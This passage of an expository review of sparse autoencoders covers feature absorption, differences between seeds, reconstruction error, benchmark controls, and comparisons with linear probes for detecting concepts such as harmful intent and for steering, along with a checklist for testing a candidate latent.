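The merged version therefore has the lower sparsity penalty. It requires the general latent's encoder to learn an exception for "lion". With the encoder vector (1, −1), the latent scores 1 on "lamp" and 0 on "lion". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. The "lion" latent has absorbed the "starts with L" direction, so the general latent does not activate on "lion" even though the word starts with L.

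Training can reach this state gradually. If the "lion" latent takes over a share δ of the general direction, the total activity on "lion" is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the total falls from 2 to 1, because they let the merged direction grow longer than length one. Fixing the length, as is usual in practice, makes the saving smaller but does not remove it. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but merging helps them as well, since it frees one of the k places for something else.

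Chanin and colleagues isolated the cause in a toy experiment, training an SAE with four latents on data made from four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature perfectly. They then changed one thing, making feature 1 occur only with feature 0. The SAE merged the two as in the example, while the other two latents still matched their features perfectly. When feature 0 also varied in strength, the absorption became partial. With both features at strength 1, the latent for feature 0 fired at 0.22, but when feature 0 dropped to 0.75, the latent did not fire. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases.

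The language model experiments used prompts that ask Gemma 2 2B for a word's first letter, and Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe on the activations and took the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe. No SAE's latents did as well as the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents per token, the letter latents caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

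One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", although a probe for words starting with S classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A second latent fired on "short" in various spellings. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent normally would.

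Chanin and colleagues checked that the model relied on this contribution by setting latents to zero one at a time and measuring how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. On "short", removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they took the probe's direction out of that latent, removing the rest of it no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore got the letter S from the latent for "short".

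They then counted such cases across hundreds of SAEs. A token counted as absorbed if the probe detected the letter, none of the latents for that letter fired, and one other latent with some of the letter's direction had a much larger effect than the rest. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The count is probably too low because it excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. They also couldn't count cases beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has already moved the letter information to the position where the model gives its answer.

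Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries. This weakens the case for training a bigger SAE to find a missing concept, because each specific latent it adds can absorb more general ones. If a dictionary has latents for Camden, Hackney and Islington, a latent for "London borough" might fire only on the boroughs that lack their own latents. Its strongest examples would look convincing and wouldn't show that those three were missing.

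First letters are a favourable case for absorption because a word always determines its first letter and the general feature is very common. Many concepts of interest, such as a formal tone, aren't guaranteed by any particular word, and the toy results suggest that absorption weakens as the implication becomes less reliable. The spelling experiments therefore don't show how often absorption affects latents for deception or bias, which are the uses Chanin and colleagues worry about.

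### What nested dictionaries change

Matryoshka SAEs remove much of the incentive for absorption. Suppose the small inner dictionary contains the "starts with L" latent and only the full dictionary contains "lion". The small dictionary has to reconstruct (1, 1) by itself, with a squared error of 1 if its latent fires at 1 and 2 if it doesn't fire. The full dictionary has no error either way. With λ = 0.1, separate latents give a loss of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 on "lion", while full absorption gives 2 + 0.14 = 2.14. The loss is lowest when the "starts with L" latent fires at about 0.95, so the latent still fires on "lion", with only slight absorption.

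*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports a toy experiment modelled on that of Chanin and colleagues. As expected, the general latent in an ordinary SAE did not activate whenever one of its more specific features was present, while the general latent in a Matryoshka SAE still did. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption and splitting than other types on SAEBench, a set of standard tests, with competitive reconstruction. Training them takes more compute because it involves several reconstructions.

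The protection depends on the general latent being in a smaller dictionary than the specific ones. "Starts with L" is common enough to be included there, but "London borough" probably isn't. If "London borough" first appears at the same level as "Camden", no smaller dictionary's reconstruction depends on it firing on Camden, so the original incentive for it to stay silent there returns. A Matryoshka SAE may therefore help less with rare concepts than its average scores suggest.

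### Another training run

An SAE starts from random values, so a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP block in Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

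The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latents from two SAEs can't be matched by index. Paulo and Belrose instead used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

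By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 30%. The 0.7 threshold is a choice, but most pairs were either very similar or nearly unrelated, so near misses alone don't explain the low overlap.

Some of the unpaired latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell which passages activated it with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast, and most unpaired latents had low or average scores. Still, someone looking for country names in legal citations could have found a good latent with one seed and none with the other.

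Would training several SAEs solve the problem? If a concept had a 0.3 probability of getting a latent in each run, independently of the other runs, the probability of finding it at least once in five runs would be

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the average 42% chance of a counterpart in each other run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have none. Latents instead differ widely in how often they recur, with some turning up in nearly every run and others in almost none.

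In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, about 10% reappeared in at most 5%, and relatively few were close to the middle. A concept that gets a latent in 2% of runs has about a 10% chance of getting one in at least one of five runs. If the concept is missing because it is too rare or because other latents absorb it, changing the seed does not remove the cause.

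These figures are not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, though they look more reassuring, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and their dictionary had half as many latents. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, which is a problem for anyone who needs a large dictionary to find a rare concept.

The type of SAE also makes a difference. Braun and colleagues had already found that two ReLU SAEs with different seeds learned similar directions on GPT-2 Small, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty overlap more than TopK ones. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each SAE, suggest that this stability has a price:

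| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Reappear in at most 5% of runs | Reappear in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

At similar sparsity, the ReLU SAE was by far the most stable across seeds but left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, against 10.8% for TopK. Because it is stable, a ReLU SAE that misses a concept will probably miss it again when trained with another seed. With longer training, the share of unstable latents in TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

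### How much do the unstable latents matter?

Unstable latents, the ones that rarely reappear, seem to be less important on average. In the GPT-2 SAEs, they fired on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more often about surface details. For example, 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

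However, a low average effect is to be expected of any rare concept, however much it matters when it comes up.

SAEs from different runs may cover the same region of activation space but divide it into different latents. The four-latent dictionary in the previous section, which reconstructed perfectly at any rotation, is a small example. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a larger one on artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in generic directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run. They also consistently found the plane, but a latent for one of the 20 features in it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

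The unstable latents of the GPT-2 SAEs partly fit this pattern. Their directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions than those of the stable latents, and the main directions of the region they occupied in one run also described that region well in other runs. A concept whose latent disappears with a new seed may thus still be present as a mixture of other latents. But knowing that a concept lies in this region doesn't narrow the search much. By the measure that Gerasimov and colleagues use, the region has about 59% to 65% as many effective dimensions as the whole activation space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. They also say that their evidence doesn't show that every unstable latent arises in this way.

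Researchers can combine the runs instead of choosing one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE of the original size from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and was more stable. This method is useful when other researchers need to be able to reproduce the dictionary. For finding a rare concept, it is better to search the whole pool before the selection, which may discard the relevant latent.

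### The reconstruction error

No combination of latents will reveal a concept that the reconstruction leaves out. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied this reconstruction error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), using public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Random noise could not be predicted from the activation, so they checked whether the error could be by fitting linear regressions on 150,000 activations and testing them on 97,000 others.

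The size of the error was highly predictable. For most SAEs, a linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. The error vector itself was harder to predict, with 15% to 72% of its variation explained, depending on the SAE. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens.

A missing latent would produce predictable error. Suppose the model represents "London borough" as a direction b of length one, at right angles to every direction in the dictionary. The SAE then leaves out (x·b)b, which is a linear function of the activation x, so the regression can recover it in full. Predictable error doesn't prove that such a feature exists, because a group of dense components with no clear meaning could also produce it.

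Engels and colleagues divide the error into three parts: one that shrinks as dictionaries grow, which they attribute to absent features, a linearly predictable part that remains even in very large dictionaries, and a nonlinear part that the regression cannot predict. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active per token, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

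where W is the number of latents. The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122 whatever the size. The formula gives the following shares of the total variance:

| Latents | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1,048,576 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 18.6% |

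The last row holds only if the trend continues far beyond the dictionary sizes anyone has trained. If it does, more than half of the smaller SAE's error will remain however large the dictionary becomes. The 3.3% left for absent features in the million-latent SAE is a share of variance, not of concepts, so a very large number of rare concepts could fit within it.

The nonlinear part of the error seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and had latents that were harder to interpret. The linear part is therefore the better place to start searching for a missing concept. The nonlinear part still matters to the model's predictions, because leaving either part out of the activations made them worse, roughly in proportion to the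 size of the error removed.

Nonlinear error could come from the limits of the encoder. Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each input. Reconstruction improved, but the nonlinear error fell only slightly. Most of it must have some other cause, possibly that activations are not simply sums of single directions.

### Concepts that are not single directions

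Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Suppose, for example, that a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that the activation is at the centre when the text mentions no day. A latent can then represent Monday, because a flat boundary can separate Monday's point from the other six and from the centre.

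No ReLU latent in this plane can represent "day of the week". Such a latent would need a positive score w·x + b on all seven points. The seven points sum to zero, so their average score is b, which would have to be positive. But b is also the score at the centre, so the latent would also fire when the text mentions no day. If the model also had a separate direction for "a day is mentioned", a latent could use that. Otherwise, the dictionary represents the general concept only through a group of latents.

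Different groups of latents can also represent the same concept. Seven latents, one per day, reproduce the seven points exactly with one active at a time. Four latents along the axes of the plane also reproduce them exactly, usually with two active. The activity penalty favours the seven, but if the dictionary has room for only four, it may contain no latent for any particular day. Gerasimov and colleagues cite *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* for the argument that concepts with several dimensions allow many valid sets of latents. If so, we should expect differences between seeds.

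A circle can also leave part of the activation in the error. If, for example, the model represents the night between Monday and Tuesday as a point halfway between those days on the circle, the nearest latent is about 26 degrees away. Using this latent alone leaves at least 19% of the squared length unexplained. Adding the other neighbour would remove the error, but it would require more latent activity or, in a TopK SAE, use another of the k active latents.

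Circles lie within a plane, so a researcher who finds the right group of latents can recover the whole structure. Engels and colleagues also mention features in small recurrent networks that form onion-like layers and do not fit into any linear subspace. That work used synthetic tasks, and it is unclear how common such features are in large language models. If a wanted concept has this form, no single latent or fixed weighted sum of latents will represent it properly.

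## How can one check that the right feature was found, and would a supervised method do better?

A latent whose description fits the wanted concept will usually come from an SAE that scores well on standard tests. These tests measure how much of the variance the SAE explains, how well a description predicts when a latent fires, and how useful the latents are for classifying texts or changing the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues found that an SAE often does not need the right features to get such scores.

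### High scores without the right features

They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so there was room for every feature.

When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

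An SAE can explain most of the variance and miss most of the features because a few features account for most of what happens. The frequencies in this experiment were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common share q of the features accounts for this share of all occurrences:

1 − 10^(−4.3q)

For q = 0.08, this is about 55%. An SAE that has found only the most common 8% of features can therefore represent over half of all occurrences directly, and it can approximate some of the rest with mixtures of latents. Explained variance is thus almost no help in checking whether an SAE has found a particular feature among the other 92%.

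Real activations come with no such list of features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with controls in which one part stays at or near its random starting values. One control freezes the decoder directions and trains the rest. A "soft-frozen" control trains the decoder directions too, but keeps their cosine similarity with their starting values at 0.8 or above. A third freezes the encoder vectors and trains the thresholds and the decoder. If the tests measured whether training had found the model's features, the fully trained SAEs should score much higher than the controls.

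In the probing test, the researchers pick the single latent that best distinguishes texts with a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from texts without it. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test starts from a fact such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some latents' values on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the averages over three seeds were:

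| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder vectors | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Descriptions predicted the activity of soft-frozen latents with an accuracy of about 0.87, compared with about 0.90 for fully trained ones. TopK SAEs showed the same pattern as BatchTopK SAEs, so the success of TopK SAEs on artificial data is not a good reason to prefer them for a language model.

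Random directions can do well at probing because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents. Suppose each latent fired on a random half of all texts. With eight texts about a concept and eight others, a given latent would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of firing on exactly the eight about the concept, so about one latent in the dictionary would separate the texts perfectly by luck. Larger sets of examples make a perfect separation by luck unlikely, but some latents in a dictionary of this size will still happen to correlate with any given concept.

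The results are less damaging to SAEs than they first appear, because no single control matches the trained SAE on every test. Korznikov and colleagues report control scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.72 for trained SAEs on both, but the two control scores come from different controls. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

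The editing scores also have a high baseline, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by leaving all the other facts alone. In the two other layers, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so they had little editing ability for a control to match. One control on Llama 3 8B scored 0.485 for editing even though it explained none of the variance and classified texts at chance level.

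The soft-frozen control, which matches the trained SAE at editing in layer 12, is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. Requiring a cosine of 0.95 with the starting point reduces the possible overlap to 0.31. Under that stricter limit, the control scored 0.681 on editing and 0.637 on probing, so it kept much of its performance.

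Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs. A dictionary with the right features would score well on these tests, but so do some dictionaries without them. Anyone who wants to rely on a latent to represent a particular concept therefore has to test it on examples labelled for that concept.

### What labelled examples make possible

With labelled examples, one can also train a linear probe, a classifier with one weight for each dimension of the activation x:

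p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 on examples of the concept and close to 0 on the others. A simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

A probe and the difference in means can give different directions. Suppose the concept adds (1, 1) to the activation, while something unrelated varies a lot along the second coordinate. With enough examples, the difference in means is close to (1, 1), which is what the model adds. The probe puts most of its weight on the first coordinate because the second is noisy, so its direction is close to (1, 0). This makes the probe better at detecting the concept, but the difference in means is a better estimate of what to add when steering.

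Neither method has to fit many concepts into a limited dictionary, so a concept can be rare in ordinary text as long as someone can collect examples of it. But both will also pick up whatever else distinguishes the two sets of examples. SAEs might have an advantage here, because if latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should have fewer ways to fit accidents of the data.

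### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a place is in Manhattan from a name like "Inwood Basketball Courts", or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They took Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token of each text, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear classifier on those. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including a linear probe.

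Anyone who tries many SAE classifiers will find some that beat the alternatives by luck. To avoid counting these lucky wins, Kantamneni and colleagues compared two imagined researchers, one who can choose from the five standard methods and one who can also choose SAE classifiers. Each researcher chooses the best method for each task on validation data and only then measures it on test data.

With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the SAE option performed best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it slightly lowered average test performance. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, so they reduced the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Neither change gave SAEs a meaningful advantage. They also corrupted up to half of the labels. This made the validation data unreliable, so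 they compared an SAE classifier directly with a linear probe and again found no advantage.

They also trained classifiers on one kind of text and tested them on another, for example by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The linear probe often did better on the changed texts than the SAE classifier. The eight latents in one SAE classifier for the phrase "living room" included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant of the eight improved its performance on the changed texts, but recognising politicians seemed to need all eight latents. The experiments used a layer where the standard methods did best, which may have favoured those methods somewhat.

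Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported similar findings in 2025 for a single, more consequential concept, harmful intent, which they tried to detect in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The data included harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for the word count of a dangerous-sounding text. The 3,850 test prompts used disguises and harmless tasks that did not appear in training.

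A linear probe was nearly perfect on these new prompts, with an AUC of over 0.999. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) No single latent could separate even the training prompts well. Classifiers using about 20 latents could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did noticeably worse on the new disguises, which was the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected.

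Part of the problem was that the SAEs' training text did not include the model's own chat responses. Further training on chats closed about half of the gap to the linear probe. Adding the prompts used to train the probes, which were full of the wanted concept, made no significant further difference and still did not produce a latent that matched the probe.

The reconstruction error also contained some of the missing information. Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the activations lowered its AUC by only 0.002 on prompts like those in training, but by 0.048 on the new ones. A dictionary can therefore seem to preserve a concept if it is tested only on familiar examples.

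Smith and colleagues don't know why the SAEs did worse. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the linear probe found a useful mixture and the SAE missed nothing. Or the model may have such a feature, and the SAE failed to learn it. In either case, the linear probe is the better choice for detecting harmful requests.

The team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority and turned to other topics, such as how a model changes during further training. Its reasons included these results, other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, and known problems such as absorption. The team speculates that the field has invested too much in SAEs, but it does not consider them useless and still uses them for some purposes.

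### Changing the model's output

Even if a probe detects a feature better than a sparse autoencoder does, it may not control the model better. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared the two approaches on a task that researchers understand unusually well. GPT-2 Small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The relevant facts are which name should come next, which name occurs twice and which name comes first.

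Makelov and colleagues computed a vector for each possible value of these facts. The vector for "Mary comes next", for instance, is the average activation on prompts where Mary is the answer minus the average over all prompts. To change the answer from John to Mary, they subtracted John's vector and added Mary's. They then checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did when they inserted activations from a prompt where Mary was the answer.

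The SAE version of the edit removed one latent and added another. Ordinary ReLU SAEs did markedly worse than the averages, even when trained only on activations from this task, and worse still when trained on general web text. Two variants, TopK and gated SAEs, came close to the averages after training on the task. They did best when an algorithm chose the latents that brought the activation closest to its target, regardless of what those latents seemed to mean, and less well when the researchers chose latents by how well they matched "Mary" or "John".

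SAEs can therefore offer precise control, but these SAEs were trained on little except the sentences in question, and the algorithm had access to the target activation for each edit. Makelov and colleagues also tested an SAE with random, fixed decoder directions, as Korznikov and colleagues did later. It did significantly worse than trained SAEs, so a sufficiently demanding editing test can show that training helps.

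Tests of steering in open-ended text have been less favourable. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. A language model judges each steered response from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A response with perfect scores for concept and instruction but only 1 for fluency gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, as when a response repeatedly mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

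Defenders of SAEs reply that such results depend on which latents people steer with. Arad and colleagues showed that latents with fitting descriptions may have no useful effect, and they propose choosing latents by an output score. The score measures how much more likely the model is to produce the words that a latent's decoder direction points towards when the latent is amplified. Removing latents with low output scores raised the success rate of steering, even in later layers, where good latents for steering are more common.

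Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs for three language models, using AxBench scoring. They also tried their own criterion, which picks the latents whose amplification most changes the probability of the model's most likely next word.

| How they chose latents | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
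| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in next-word probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that their criterion beats the output score by 52.52% on average. This figure matches the difference in percentage points between the two criteria's gains over no selection. Dividing the scores in the table gives smaller advantages of 41%, 37% and 13%. For gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, the new criterion did worse, scoring 0.143 against 0.389 for the output score.

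Selection roughly doubles the scores, though they remain far below the maximum of 2. Much of this gain doesn't help someone with a particular concept in mind. Each latent in the experiment came with its own concept, so removing latents that steer badly also removes their concepts from the test. If the only latent for "London borough" has no effect, selection can't provide a better one. Selection does help when several latents match the same concept, as often happens after feature splitting.

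Wang and colleagues also tested whether more interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of SAEs and is 1 if the more interpretable one always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if there is no pattern. The result was 0.298, so the two rankings agree on about 65% of pairs. When they restricted the test to latents with strong effects on the next word, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. A high average interpretability score is therefore a poor reason to choose an SAE for steering. Because the study compared whole SAEs, it did not test whether the better described of two latents for the same concept steers better.

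The most favourable recent result for SAEs relies on labelled data. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that SAEs can come close to LoRA (a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights) on AxBench if a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents. This suggests that the dictionaries often did contain useful latents, but the earlier selection method missed them. However, the supervised procedure gives up one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they work without labels.

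*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the latents with the highest statistical association with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Its method also uses a linear probe to help find latents. Those whose directions resemble the probe's tend to work about as well as the top-scoring ones, so adding them can recover parts of a concept that the SAE has split.

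### Concepts nobody has labelled

All these comparisons start with a concept that someone has already named. *Position* argues that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, for example when researchers want to know what distinguishes two sets of texts or why a model makes biased predictions. Researchers can't train a probe for such a concept in advance, because they don't yet know what it is. The negative results concern detecting or steering known concepts, while *Position* cites positive results in which SAEs discovered unknown ones. An auditor could, for example, use an SAE to look for unexpected concepts that influence a hiring model.

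In the DeepMind experiments, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, and found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, which also made the linear probe more reliable. Without the SAE, the probe might have learned to recognise questions.

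An ordinary linear probe can also reveal accidental differences between sets of texts. Kantamneni and colleagues got results similar to those from SAEs by looking at the texts on which a probe responded most strongly. This method takes more work when the accidental difference isn't the main thing the probe has learned. It also requires two labelled sets of texts to compare, though not a label for the difference itself.

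Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a different objection in the discussion of the DeepMind results. He argued that even a perfect decomposition into human concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe. The experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he sees no strong reason to expect that they would. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small disadvantage for the SAEs would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggests that the SAEs lacked the right concept or that the model has no such concept.

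Marks's objection is convincing about what a perfect SAE would achieve, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use existing SAEs, because a single latent could not fit even the training data for harmful intent.

Marks would rather test SAEs on problems where people know the concept but have no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier that predicts professions from biographies relies on gender, and profession and gender go together in all the available data. A linear probe trained on this data can't separate them, but a person can read the latents' descriptions and switch off the latents about gender. Marks and colleagues did this successfully in earlier work. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts this as a sign that the task was easier than it looked.

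The argument from discovery is sound, but latents can still be missing. An SAE may reveal a concept nobody had thought of and miss a more important one without anyone noticing. An auditor also can't conclude from the absence of a latent for deception that the model doesn't represent deception. Once an SAE has revealed a concept, researchers can collect labelled examples of it and check whether a probe detects it better than the latent that revealed it.

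### Testing a candidate latent

Someone who has found a latent that might represent "London borough" can test it as follows.

1. Collect the test examples without looking at the latent's activations. Include passages that mention a borough without the word "borough", and near misses such as Manhattan, Soho (a London district but not a borough) and the phrase "borough council" in a text about another town. Set half of the examples aside, and use only the other half to choose between candidates.

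2. Count false alarms on the near misses and on ordinary text. The interpretability test of Korznikov and colleagues uses 50 passages on which a latent fires and 50 random others, which is an easy test for a rare concept. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of passages about boroughs and on 0.1% of others. With equal numbers of each, 99.9% of its activations would be correct. If only one passage in 10,000 is about a borough, the figure falls to about 8%.

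3. Count the passages about boroughs on which the latent stays silent, and look at which boroughs they mention. If it always misses Camden, a latent for Camden may have absorbed the concept. A small sample can hide such gaps: even if the latent fires on all of 50 held-out passages, it could still miss up to about 6% of such passages in general.

4. Change the latent's activation and see what happens to the output. Turning it down should impair answers about boroughs and leave other answers alone, and turning it up should make boroughs more prominent in fluent text. Compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length, and try a range of strengths. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), between 2.7% and 46% of the selected latents in a 9-billion-parameter model needed more than the strongest setting tested, depending on the layer. A latent that does nothing at moderate strength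 may therefore still have an effect.

5. Train a linear probe and compute a difference in means from the same examples that were used to choose the latent, and give them the same tests. If possible, also pick the best latent from an SAE with random decoder directions, which shows how much of the result comes from searching a large dictionary. Training one of these took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on a single GPU.

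If the latent does as well as the probe on held-out examples and has the expected effect on the output, that is a good reason to use it. If the probe succeeds where the latent fails, the activations contain information about the concept that the latent doesn't capture, and a group of latents may do better. The probe also needs the causal test, because it can detect information that the model never uses. If the probe also fails, the concept may be easier to find at another layer, or the model may not represent it along any single direction.

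## Does a dictionary of activations show what the weights compute?

A linear probe can detect information that the model never uses, and so can an SAE. Training fits an SAE to a layer's activations, regardless of how later layers use them. Braun and colleagues warned in 2024 that SAEs may therefore learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computations. Critics have since developed this into a general argument against interpreting one layer's activations in isolation.

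### Features of the data and features of the model

A model computes its activations from text, so any regularity in the text can show up in them. A model with limited capacity learns to use only some of these regularities. The critics therefore distinguish features of the data, which help describe the activations compactly, from features of the model, which later layers use. An SAE's training loss depends only on how compactly and accurately it describes the activations.

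Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, which later layers use for different purposes, but only the pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) occur in the text. Latents along the two axes would have a total activity of 3 on every token. Latents pointing towards the pairs, in the directions (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), reproduce the activations just as well with a single latent active at 2.24. The loss is lower with these pair latents, although the model never uses either pair as a unit.

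Something similar could happen to a wanted concept. If a model represents the tone and the language of a text separately, an SAE with four latents may learn "formal English", "informal English", "formal French" and "informal French", because each text then needs one active latent instead of two. Someone looking for "formal tone" would find it split between two latents. SAEs don't always learn such combinations. If three features from each of two sets are active at once, representing them takes nine combined latents but only six separate ones. But the activations alone don't show which description matches how later layers use them.

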